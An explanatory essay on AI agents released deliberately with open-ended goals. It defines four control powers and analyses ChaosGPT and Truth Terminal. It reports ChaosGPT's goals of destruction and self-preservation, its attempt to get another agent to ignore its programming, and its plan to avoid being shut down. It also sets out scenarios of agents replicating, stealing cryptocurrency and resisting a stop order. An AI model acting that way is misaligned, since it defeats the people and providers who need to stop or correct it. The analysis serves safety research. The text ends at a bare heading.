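# Deliberately Released AI Agents and the Meaning of Loss of Control

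## Released agents and the powers that make up control

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and taking successive actions toward a goal. Companies sell agents that fix software or answer customers, with a person setting the task and looking at the result. A small number of people have instead deliberately started agents on the open internet with an open-ended goal and little or no plan to supervise them. The best-known cases are ChaosGPT, an agent from 2023 whose instructions told it to destroy humanity, and Truth Terminal, an agent with a social media account that became involved with cryptocurrency in 2024. Such agents raise the question of whether anyone has lost control if the person who started the agent never meant to control it. The answer depends on what control consists of and who holds it, which depends on how agents work.

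### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot runs the model in a chat window and waits for the user after each reply. A developer can turn the model into an agent by adding software that checks its output for requests to use a tool, such as a web search, a command on a computer or a post to a website. The software carries out each request and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next request. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by this cycle of observing, thinking, acting and observing again.

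Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe the parts in unusually concrete terms in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model of the user's choice to files, tools and messaging services. For two weeks, they let twenty researchers try to break the agents. Each agent had its own rented cloud machine, which ran around the clock. Its instructions were plain text files that set out a persona, operating rules and details about the user, and OpenClaw inserted them into the model's input at every turn. Its memory was also stored in text files, one for the long term and one for each day. Its tools included email, the chat service Discord and a command line. The loop came from a "heartbeat", which by default prompted the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and act on anything that needed attention. The agents could edit all of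 these files, including their own operating instructions.

In practice, humans initiated most of what the agents did. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and even after the team repaired the setup, the agents did not use the heartbeat to advance a long project unless someone told them how. Many actions that looked autonomous depended on a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. Newer agents may need less of this help, but the finding is a reason for caution whenever an owner describes an agent as acting entirely by itself.

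Another way to classify agents is by how much the model determines what the program does. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems this way in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's text. At higher levels, the model's output selects a branch of the program, or a tool and its settings. In a multi-step agent, the output also determines whether the program continues, but people still decide which functions exist. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and they list only the system as being in control. They argue that the risks to people grow along the scale because users cede more control.

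That column tracks who directs the program while it runs, but not who can shut it down, which is the main question for an agent that nobody is directing. A system at the top of the scale might run on a laptop whose owner can stop it by closing the lid, while a much simpler one might run on a machine that its owner can no longer reach.

### Open-ended goals and deliberate release

An agent with a bounded task, such as booking a table for four on Friday, can end its loop once the restaurant confirms. An open-ended goal, such as "gain followers" or "make money", is never finished, because there is always another follower or dollar to get. The loop continues until a person intervenes, the prepaid credit runs out, the software crashes or a website closes the account. An open-ended goal also makes it hard to list in advance what the agent will do. Such a goal isn't necessarily harmful, and "post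 something interesting every day" is as open-ended as any of ChaosGPT's goals.

Deliberate release means intentionally starting an agent on the open internet with an open-ended goal and little or no planned supervision. The releaser is the person or group who does this. Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. Some releases are also misuse, but a releaser may intend no harm.

An escape differs from a deliberate release because the agent gets out of an environment that its operator meant to contain it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent that someone deploys specifically to persist from a service agent that leaves its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and replicates. It calls both "unstoppable autonomous agents" because its concern is whether anyone can shut them down. The shared name is reasonable for that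 purpose, but it obscures the fact that in the first case a person agreed to the situation, and much of the argument about released agents depends on that agreement.

A leak of model weights differs from the deliberate release of an agent because a leak doesn't start an agent. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. After a leak, the company that trained the model can no longer withdraw it, which is also true when a company publishes weights intentionally. Someone else may later use the file to release an agent deliberately, but that is a separate act.

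In an ordinary product launch, a company offers an agent to customers, who give it their own tasks, and the company plans to monitor and repair the service. The line between such a launch and a deliberate release is not sharp. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported on agents from a company called iLands that begged people for $20 and said they would be shut down without it. Some of the agents pretended to be children. A firm that sends out agents like these has a product, but it may also have carried out something close to a deliberate release. Which description fits better depends on how much supervision the firm planned, which outsiders usually cannot see.

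### Who holds power over an agent

An agent depends on things that belong to other people, and most of those people can interfere with it.

The releaser usually begins with the most power. Shapira and colleagues use "owner" for the person who configures an agent, has administrative control over the place where it runs, and can change or revoke its permissions. A releaser starts out as an owner in this sense but may not remain one.

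The model provider is the company that runs the underlying model or that published its weights. If the agent sends each step to a model on the provider's computers, the provider can cut it off by closing one customer account, but a publisher has no such way to stop an agent that uses a downloaded copy. Shapira and colleagues worked with one model of each type, the proprietary Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download.

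The hosting company owns the machine on which the loop runs, which gives it power even over an agent that has money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that ending an ordinary agent's process or revoking its credentials is enough to halt it. Even an agent that earns enough to pay its own costs is still tied to a particular host or account, so shutting down that one machine can disable it no matter how much money it has.

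The platform is the service where the agent acts, such as a social network or an email provider. It can suspend the account, which takes away the agent's audience but leaves the loop running.

The holder of the wallet keys matters when the agent has cryptocurrency. A crypto wallet is a device or program that people use to access crypto assets, the coins and tokens on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). The wallet stores the private keys for the coins, not the coins themselves, as staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission explain in *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*.

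A private key is a long random passcode that authorizes payments from the wallet. Nobody can change or replace it. An owner who loses it loses the assets for good, unless they kept the "seed phrase", a list of words that restores the wallet. Anyone with a copy of the key can spend the money, so an owner who suspects that someone else has one has to move the coins to a new wallet before that person takes them.

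A memecoin is a crypto token based on a joke, an internet meme or a personality, usually with no business behind it. Its price depends almost entirely on how much attention it gets. Anybody can create one cheaply and send some to any wallet, including an agent's, without asking the agent's owner.

Cryptocurrency changes who can intervene when an agent misbehaves. Allen and colleagues note that the operator of a conventional platform can suspend the agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, whereas a blockchain has no such operator and its transactions are final. Some companies can still intervene. Circle and Tether, which issue the main dollar-linked tokens, can freeze those tokens and have done so, and an exchange that holds coins for a customer controls the keys to them. A developer who shares a wallet with an agent, as in one arrangement Qu and colleagues describe, can also hinder the agent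 by withdrawing the funds.

### Four control powers

Control over a released agent comes down to four abilities, and a person may have some of them without the others:

1. Stop the agent, so that it ceases to run and does not start again.
2. Change its instructions, so that it pursues a different goal or follows different rules.
3. Veto an action before it takes effect.
4. Take back its money and accounts.

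An assessment of control should establish who holds each power and whether it would work if that person tried to use it. Much of the confusion over released agents comes from failing to distinguish whether someone could use a power successfully from whether they try.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) already collects similar information about commercial agents, including which actions require the user's approval, how users can watch the agent work, and what emergency stops exist. It also places agents on a five-level scale of autonomy, from the user as operator to the user as observer, who has no means of involvement. The four powers exclude watching because it does not affect the agent, although a veto is of little use to someone who never monitors the agent.

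In a hypothetical case, a hobbyist wants a social media account about lighthouses. They rent a small server, install agent software and write an instruction file that reads "build a large and friendly following for lighthouses". They give the software the account's password and an API key, a passcode that lets it call a company's model, with each call billed to the hobbyist. Every 30 minutes, the software sends the model the instruction file, a memory file and the latest replies. The model might return a request to search for shipwrecks, then a draft post. Without any human review, the software publishes the post, adds a line to the memory file and goes idle until the next round.

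| Power | Hobbyist | Model provider | Hosting company | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes: end the process or delete the server | Yes, until someone connects another model | Yes, until someone moves the files to another host | Can stop the posts, not the loop |
| Change instructions | Yes: edit the file | Can alter the model, not the file | No, in normal business | No |
| Veto | Only after adding an approval step | Partly, through filters on the model's output | No | Partly, through filters on posts |
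| Take back money and accounts | Yes: reset the password, revoke the API key | Can cancel the API key | Can close the server account | Can suspend the account or restore it to the hobbyist |

The veto is the hobbyist's weakest power. Because they chose to let posts go out without approval, they can't block any particular post and can delete a bad one only after people have seen it. Their power to change instructions is also limited. If the agent can edit its own files, as the OpenClaw agents could, it may overwrite the hobbyist's correction in the next round, so a careful owner would lock the file.

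Suppose the hobbyist loses interest and does not log in for six months. They still have every power in their column, so this is unused control. If they had knowingly given away the password and the server login, it would be surrendered control. If they deleted the server and found that a copy of the agent was already posting from another machine, their attempt to stop it would have failed because of what the agent had done, and this would be defeated control. All three might look the same from the outside, since the account would keep posting about lighthouses.

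The case is harder if the agent also has a wallet. Suppose admirers have sent it a lighthouse memecoin, and the only copy of the private key is a file on the server. The hosting company can still stop the agent by wiping the machine, but that would also destroy the key, and no one could ever access the coins again. The hobbyist can avoid this by copying the key first. Someone who only had the power to stop the agent couldn't do that, and might hesitate to stop it if the coins were worth a lot.

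### A hard case for forecasters

A forecasting question asks whether an event will happen by a certain date, and people answer with probabilities. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the answer turned out to be yes or no. They state what counts as the event, what evidence settles the question and often who judges. With good criteria, people can agree on the outcome even if they disagree about most other things.

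Two readers can agree on all the facts about the lighthouse agent and still answer the question "Will an AI agent operate outside human control before 2028?" differently. One says yes because no human has directed the agent for half a year, while the other says no because the hobbyist could shut it down in a minute. They disagree about whether control means directing the agent or being able to direct it. Specialists also define loss of control differently. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, limit their study to loss of control that no human intended, while the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "passively ceding control".

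Even after the wording is settled, evidence is hard to get. A judge can read the agent's posts but cannot easily find out who still has the server login, whether a second copy of the private key exists, or how often somebody restarts the software. The releaser knows these things but may have reasons to exaggerate the agent's independence, particularly if a memecoin's price depends on it.

An accidental loss of control would require a failure that somebody was trying to prevent, but a deliberate release requires only a server and an afternoon's work. A loosely worded question could therefore resolve yes because one person, possibly someone who had bet on yes, left an agent running and walked away. Excluding every deliberate release would prevent this but create a worse problem, because the question would then resolve no even if someone released an agent on purpose, changed their mind, and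 found that nobody could stop it.

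## Obedience to a harmful instruction: ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, an anonymous programmer posted a YouTube video called "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". It runs for about 25 minutes and shows the written output of an AI agent as it looks up weapons, tries to recruit another agent and posts on Twitter. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes and trends, counted more than 119,000 views in the first week. The agent followed a plainly harmful instruction, so if control only means that an agent does what a person tells it to, nobody lost control of ChaosGPT.

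### The software and the five goals

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, free software released at the end of March 2023 that runs OpenAI's GPT models in a loop. The user gives the agent a name, a role and some goals. At each step, the model writes a short text under headings such as "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan" and "criticism", followed by a command for the software to carry out. According to Futurism, ChaosGPT could browse the internet, read and write files, exchange messages with other GPT agents and run code. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the programmer gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI".

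The programmer also gave it five goals: wiping out humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos and destruction, controlling people through manipulation, and becoming immortal. Each goal had a one-line explanation, and a user copied these explanations into *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Most of them read like descriptions of a stereotypical villain, who finds pleasure in chaos "for its own amusement or experimentation". The explanation of immortality is more specific and covers the agent's "continued existence, replication, and evolution".

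Auto-GPT normally paused after every action so the user could approve the next command, approve a fixed number of commands in advance, type in feedback or quit. ChaosGPT's programmer turned off these pauses with a setting called "continuous mode". Auto-GPT's developers advised against this mode in their installation guide, warning that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorize. The Quint reports that the warning appeared before the programmer enabled the mode, so the programmer presumably knew they were giving up the chance to approve commands before they ran.

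### Two videos and a Twitter account

The agent's first plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results and work out how to use the weapons. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. ChaosGPT then tweeted about the bomb, and its stated reason was to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

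ChaosGPT then started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. This did not work, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google alone. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reported that ChaosGPT's total real-world impact by then was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

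A second video, "Hidden Message", followed within days. In it, the agent's output ranked the five goals by how achievable they were. Destroying humanity would take "more power and resources, which I currently do not have", so the agent picked manipulation. It planned to read the comments on its tweets, reply in ways that would win supporters, and research techniques for manipulating people. In one of the resulting tweets, it announced that "the masses are easily swayed", and in another it promised a user a reward "under our rule".

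When Vice published *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, ChaosGPT's Twitter account had around 2,600 followers and fewer than a hundred likes per tweet. Harrison Dupré later reported about 10,000 followers in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* and guessed that most of them were there to watch. Twitter then banned the account, and members of the OpenAI forum discussed the ban with some amusement. One member thought it was unfair because an account that publishes its secret reasoning is obviously a joke.

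### Which model it ran on, and whether it kept running

Accounts differ on which GPT model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, while a poster in the forum thread wrote that it was mostly GPT-4. Auto-GPT's design may explain the disagreement. By default, the software used GPT-4 for its main reasoning and GPT-3.5 for lesser jobs such as summarizing files, but people without access to GPT-4 could choose to run it on GPT-3.5 alone. ChaosGPT may have used both models, or the programmer may have chosen the cheaper option. The answer doesn't affect who could stop the agent, because OpenAI ran both models.

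It is also doubtful that ChaosGPT ran for long. Vice wrote that in continuous mode it would not stop until it achieved its goals, but this mode only lets the program act without asking for approval. Someone still had to keep the computer on and pay the bill, and no outsider watched the program run day and night. Another forum poster asked how anyone knew that ChaosGPT was running at all, since anybody could run such a program on a laptop and it would stop when the laptop did.

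The public saw two videos and a Twitter feed, and Harrison Dupré presumed that the programmer had uploaded the second video. This is consistent with someone starting the program a few times, recording the screen and closing it again. Shapira and colleagues found that people had prompted much of the apparently independent activity of the agents in their study, which is another reason not to assume more than that.

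### Who could have stopped it

The programmer could stop ChaosGPT by pressing Ctrl+C, the installation guide's command for leaving continuous mode. OpenAI could also have stopped it by cancelling the key from a paid OpenAI account that Auto-GPT needed to run. Even if neither had acted, the cost would probably have ended the experiment. Auto-GPT's developers described the software as quite expensive to run and told users to set spending limits.

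Changing the instructions was nearly as easy, because the programmer had typed in the goals at the start and could quit, type in others and start again. However, continuous mode removed the option of giving feedback between actions.

The programmer gave up only the power to veto the program's actions, by adding one word to the command that started it, and could have regained that power by leaving the word out next time. While the program ran in continuous mode, however, nobody reviewed its tweets or searches before it made them.

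No reporter found that ChaosGPT had a wallet or any income. The OpenAI account was presumably the programmer's, as was the Twitter account until Twitter banned it. The ban is the only known attempt by anyone other than the programmer to use a control power against ChaosGPT. It ended the tweets, but not necessarily the loop on the programmer's computer.

The main reason to hesitate over this verdict is that ChaosGPT could run code. An agent with that ability can, in principle, copy itself to another machine, where pressing Ctrl+C on the first machine would not stop it. There is no report that ChaosGPT tried this. A copy would also have needed a key to OpenAI's models, and if it had used the programmer's key, cancelling that key would have stopped both the original and the copy. To survive, ChaosGPT would have had to get someone else's key or a different model. This was far beyond its abilities,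 since it failed even to persuade GPT-3.5 to help it.

### Misuse or loss of control

Misuse is the natural category for ChaosGPT, since the agent obeyed and people could stop it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses it under a similar category, malicious use, in a part called "Unleashing AI Agents", because its goals came from a person. The paper divides the risks into four groups by cause. Malicious use is intentional, the race between companies or states is structural, organizational failures are accidental, and "rogue AIs" have internal causes, such as an AI drifting from its goals or deceiving the people in charge of it.

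This choice makes sense because it keeps attention on the person who wrote the instructions. It also points to measures that might work before a release, such as the overview's recommendations to restrict access to dangerous capabilities, screen customers and make developers legally liable. If every program that does harm on command counted as a loss of control, the term would cover ordinary computer viruses and would no longer identify the failure that worries people about AI in particular.

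The fit is still imperfect, because ChaosGPT's programmer may have intended only to entertain or to alarm. A harmful instruction is weak evidence of a harmful intention when the person giving it knows that the agent cannot carry it out. The overview also goes beyond malice when it describes who might release a more capable agent. It mentions people who want revenge, people who welcome the replacement of humans by AI, and well-meaning people who have grown attached to a chatbot and want it to be free. Some of these people would be horrified by the results. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that malicious actors could intentionally create rogue AIs, but "rogue AIs" is the name of their fourth group, and they place this case in the first.

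Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discussed ChaosGPT under loss of control instead. They write that all it takes to lose control is "for one individual to unleash a capable, unsafeguarded AI agent". They call demonstrations like ChaosGPT "impotent" but consider what a more sophisticated system might do if told to survive and spread. It could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea has done, use the money to run copies of itself in scattered datacenters, and blackmail people who opposed it. After that, they think there may be "no wrestling back control".

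Hendrycks is the only person who worked on both texts, which assess ChaosGPT in nearly the same way, as a feeble forerunner of something worse. They differ mostly in how they sort risks. The 2025 text groups threats by whether they come from rival states, terrorists or AI systems themselves. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a bioweapon still carries out the attack, so the AI amplifies a human threat. An unleashed agent carries out its own operations, and the person who started it may have no further part in them. The text therefore allows for structural, intentional or accidental loss of control, so a deliberate release can be the cause and the result still counts as loss of control.

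This way of sorting also has a drawback when it comes to remedies. Under loss of control, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the problems of making individual AI systems controllable and of controlling large populations of agents that do AI research. Solving either problem would not help much against someone who wants the agent to be uncontrolled. The measures that could hinder that person, such as training models to refuse, filtering their output and checking customers' identities, fall under malicious use. Preventing a harmful release is still largely a problem of preventing misuse, however the release is classified. Once the agent is running, refusal training and identity checks have already failed, and the outcome depends on whether anyone can shut it down.

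The claim that one release is enough to cause loss of control also needs qualifying. ChaosGPT showed that starting an agent does not by itself defeat anyone's power to control it. The claim depends mostly on the agent being "capable" enough to keep going when people try to stop it. Until people have tried and failed to stop it, or it is clear that they would fail, the release is only a possible cause of lost control.

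### An order that cannot be withdrawn

The case for the 2025 category is strongest when the releaser has second thoughts. Suppose a programmer tells a capable agent to survive and spread, and it copies itself to forty rented machines. Three days later, the programmer regrets releasing it, shuts down the original and orders every copy to stop. Some copies never receive the order, and others receive it but keep going because the programmer had told them to survive.

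On Monday this was obedience, and also misuse if the programmer meant to do harm. By Thursday it is defeated control, because someone has tried to stop the agent and failed. The copies are still following Monday's instruction but are ignoring or missing Thursday's, so anyone who thinks an obedient agent cannot be out of control has to explain which instruction counts. Obedience to the first instruction does not help the people who have to deal with the copies. Similarly, a fire can do just what an arsonist wanted and still spread until even the arsonist can't put it out.

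ChaosGPT's fifth goal, its own continued existence and replication, already raised this problem. An agent that pursued that goal competently would have to resist being switched off, so obeying the instruction would mean resisting control. The agent's output in the second video includes a note to avoid exposure to human authorities "who might try to shut me down". Nothing came of the note, but if a far more capable agent wrote it, the fact that it was only following instructions would be a poor defence.

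A programmer who orders an agent to resist shutdown may have no right to complain when it does. But the provider, the hosting companies and the platforms also have powers to control the agent, and they did not agree to give up those powers. If they try to shut the agent down and fail, they have lost control of it, even if the programmer is pleased with the result.

A release can be both misuse and a loss of control, because misuse depends on why a person started the agent, and loss of control depends on whether people can still stop or redirect it. A release can begin as misuse and later become a loss of control, or become one without any misuse. ChaosGPT is a doubtful case of misuse because the programmer's intention is unclear, and people did not lose control of it.

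### How much of its harmlessness was weakness

ChaosGPT might have been harmless because it was incapable, because its model held back, or because its programmer was not serious. Some evidence supports each explanation.

Incapacity is the best-supported explanation for ChaosGPT's failure. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it could not form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. It had a web browser and could run code, and it used them to look up the largest bomb.

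The model's training also seems to have played a part. The 2023 overview describes ChaosGPT as a project that bypassed GPT-4's safety filters, but the second agent repeatedly refused to help with weapons research. The main agent's plans also included a reminder to keep its methods of manipulation legal. The reminder could come from safety training or from the kind of caution common in business plans, and the videos do not show which.

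It is hard to judge how serious the programmer was. Somebody who wanted to do damage would probably have done more than start the program and publish its output. A determined person could have supplied stolen passwords, more money or a list of targets, and helped the agent whenever it got stuck. ChaosGPT is therefore weak evidence about what a malicious person could have achieved with the same model, even in 2023.

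Incapacity is also the explanation that later models have weakened most. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier simulation of a small company, which no model had beaten until April, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in.

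GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The conditions favoured the model because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result measures what the model can do, and a customer using the public version against a real company would face obstacles that the test left out.

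Even so, it removes one of the three weaknesses from the 2023 list, since an agent running this model could hack computers, at least under those conditions. Hours of unaided work toward a distant objective also suggest that planning is no longer the barrier it was for ChaosGPT. The test did not measure whether an agent could survive and spread while people tried to remove it, which is the ability that matters most for defeated control. Breaking into other people's machines would give an agent somewhere to run, but the agent would also have to stay unnoticed and keep its access to a model.

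Someone who wanted to repeat the ChaosGPT experiment with Astra would first have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An agent in a loop can rephrase a refused request many times, so the remaining 8.5 percent matters, but repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice and close the account. ChaosGPT was harmless largely because of GPT's limited abilities, but the harmlessness of a successor running on a model like Astra would depend much more on refusals, monitoring and the provider's power to cut off the customer.

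These protections are much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download. The releaser can retrain such a model to stop refusing, and there is no customer account or API key for the developer to cancel. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which gives some protection for a while. In its 2025 tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found them six to ten months behind. It has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, a programmer could give ChaosGPT's five goals to an agent that can break into networks.

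## Apparent autonomy: Truth Terminal and its money

When Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, connected an agent called Truth Terminal to X (formerly Twitter) in June 2024, he kept the step that ChaosGPT's programmer had switched off, in which a person approves each action. He has said that Truth Terminal cannot post without him. It still became the best-known example of an AI that got rich by itself, because strangers sent it cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars on paper. This is a case of hidden human steering, in which a person selects or shapes what an agent does while much of the audience believes the agent acts alone. Ayrey did not conceal his role, but people often left it out when they retold the story.

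### The Infinite Backrooms and a badly trained imitation

In March 2024, Ayrey connected two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to talk to each other indefinitely. He published the conversations on the website Infinite Backrooms. Pirate Wires, an online magazine that interviewed him a year later, reported that he had primed one copy with talk of self-awareness and prompted the other to simulate a computer. Over some 9,000 conversations, the two often turned to Hindu, Taoist and Buddhist ideas. In one, they produced a mock religion based on "Goatse", an obscene image that pranksters have tricked people into opening since 1999. *Truth Terminal*, a profile on the cryptocurrency site Solana Compass, describes the conversations as having no human in the loop. However, Walker (2025) writes in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, a BBC profile, that Ayrey's goading helped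 produce the religious text.

Ayrey then wanted a model that would imitate him and talk to Claude in his place. He took Llama, a model whose weights Meta publishes, and fine-tuned it by training it further on a small collection of text. The collection included his conversations with Claude, which he had used as a kind of diary, and a paper he had written about the Goatse religion. A mistake in his code gave far too much weight to the moments when Claude had refused his requests. The resulting model wrote like an attention-seeking teenager from an early internet forum.

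Truth Terminal first posted on 17 June 2024. An online reconstruction of events, also called *Truth Terminal*, found no mention of Goatse until 8 July, when the agent answered a user who had written about "deep shitposts". The reconstruction treats this as an example of a "sleeper agent", a model with a behaviour that stays dormant until something triggers it. A simpler explanation is that Ayrey had trained the model on a paper about Goatse, and a crude question brought the subject up.

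### Andreessen's bitcoin and the GOAT coin

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among the account's first few dozen followers. In July, he publicly discussed money with it. Ettinger, writing for the Daily Dot, listed the requests in the agent's posts: a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey.

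Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000. Ayrey told Walker that Andreessen had first asked him privately whether the agent was truly autonomous, but Andreessen did not respond to the BBC. The crypto news site Protos argued in *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey. After the transfer, somebody moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. Ettinger could not tell whether the agent had any way to use a wallet.

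On the evening of 10 October, the agent posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an anonymous account replied with a link to GOAT, a new memecoin named after the species. Ayrey says that neither he nor Truth Terminal created the coin. According to the reconstruction, he asked the agent two hours later whether it endorsed GOAT and would buy any. Twelve minutes later, the agent's account endorsed the coin.

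Traders rushed to buy GOAT, and many holders sent some of their coins to the agent's wallet. Accounts of what followed often confuse the value of the coin with the value of the wallet. A coin's market value is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, nearly all of which belonged to other people. One viral post led readers to think that the AI was worth $150 million, when its wallet held less than half a million. Figures from Ettinger, Walker, the crypto site CryptoRank and Yu, Zhao and Sui's *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of crypto agents, show how far apart the two sums were:

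| Date | Market value of all GOAT | Value of Truth Terminal's wallet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 | Over $250 million | Just under $500,000 | Ettinger |
| November 2024 | Over $1 billion | – | Walker |
| Early 2025 | – | $43 million | CryptoRank |
| Early 2025 (peak) | – | Over $66 million | Walker |
| October 2025 | About $80 million | – | Walker |
| 30 November 2025 | – | $17,485 | Yu and colleagues |

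Walker also gives a lower peak for the wallet, about $50 million. Either sum would have been very hard to spend. CryptoRank reported that the wallet contained more than 500 donated memecoins, most of which nobody could sell in quantity without sharply lowering their price. GOAT was a small part of the total. Index.vn valued the wallet's GOAT at about $1.5 million when the wallet was worth around $40 million, although the article dates this to April 2024, before GOAT existed.

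Falling prices alone probably don't explain the apparent near-total loss in the last figure of the table. Yu and colleagues found that agent tokens fell by 93 percent on average from their peaks, which would have left more than $4 million of the $66 million. Sales, transfers or wallets that the study did not count could explain the rest of the drop.

### Who looks after the money

In October 2024, Ayrey said that he managed the agent's wallet himself, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He never claimed that the agent managed it. He planned to transfer the wallet to a trust or something similar and to leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. By December, moving the funds required approval from Ayrey and other members of a "Truth Terminal council".

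In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallet and the project's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes this as a short-term arrangement, with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. That month he also sold some of the wallet's Fartcoin in a private deal. Fartcoin was another memecoin launched by strangers, who took its name from one of the agent's conversations. Pirate Wires reported that its market value reached $2.4 billion.

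The foundation is apparently what Walker calls the Truth Collective. In October 2025, Walker described it as a future non-profit that would own the agent's assets until the law allows AI systems to own property. The project's roadmap still listed this "legal container" as in progress when Solana Compass later profiled the project. No published account reports that the agent has taken over the wallet.

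### How a post reached X

Ayrey's descriptions to Walker and in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with a research organization, give the following sequence:

1. Software that Ayrey calls World Interface shows the model its X feed and lets it enter commands as if it were using a computer.
2. The model writes a command to post, followed by the text of the post. It can produce several alternatives from the same starting point, which Ayrey calls branches.
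3. Ayrey reads the branches. If the agent is about to post something truly harmful, he prompts it for more options, and he tries to choose the one that best represents its intent.
4. He approves the choice, and the post goes out.

This is consistent with his statements in The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* that the agent "writes all of its own tweets" and that he does not inject messaging into its prompts. A person can steer an agent by choosing among its drafts, without writing any of them. The reconstruction also reproduces part of the text that the model received from its interface, including an instruction in capital letters to always return to Twitter. Ayrey, or somebody working with him, had therefore told the model how to spend its time, if not what opinions to express.

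By contrast, *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the notes to a podcast episode, describes the bot as an "autonomous chatbot" that generated its posts independently, and the reconstruction also calls the posting autonomous. Ayrey may have reviewed some posts more carefully than others, since the account often posts dozens of times a day. He said publicly in October 2024 that he had deleted two posts that contained the Goatse image, so he had either approved them too quickly or not reviewed them at all.

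The endorsement of GOAT is much less in doubt. Ayrey told Walker that he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, looked at all the possible answers, found that they agreed, and approved the post.

Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he also kept Truth Terminal from tweeting some material, and he built a filter to reduce its exchanges about cryptocurrency. By then, people hoping to promote their coins were bombarding the account. It once posted about a token after a user threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Strangers could therefore also steer the agent through the replies it read, and Ayrey's review served as a safeguard against this.

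### The four powers over posts and wallet

| Power | Posts | Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ayrey can shut down the agent, and X can suspend the account | Ayrey and the council can refuse to move funds, but cannot stop strangers from sending coins |
| Change instructions | Ayrey can change the software, add filters or retrain the model | Ayrey and the council decide what to hold or sell |
| Veto | Ayrey can reject a draft before it appears | Ayrey and the council can refuse a transfer |
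| Take back money and accounts | Ayrey has the account's login | People can move the coins, but often cannot sell them near their quoted price |

Unlike ChaosGPT's programmer, Ayrey kept the veto. Meta had very little control, because Ayrey had trained his own copy of Llama. He has not locked himself out of the account or the wallet, whereas the makers of some other agents have tried to lock themselves out of theirs.

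The only serious failure of control in the story involved human attackers. On 29 October 2024, they used forged documents to impersonate Ayrey to the company that managed his website domain, and took over his personal X account. They advertised their own coin and made about $600,000 before its price collapsed. Ayrey regained access to the account after three days. Truth Terminal's account and wallets were unaffected, but a similar attack on them could have taken away several of Ayrey's powers at once, without any action by the agent.

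### What an AI millionaire would need

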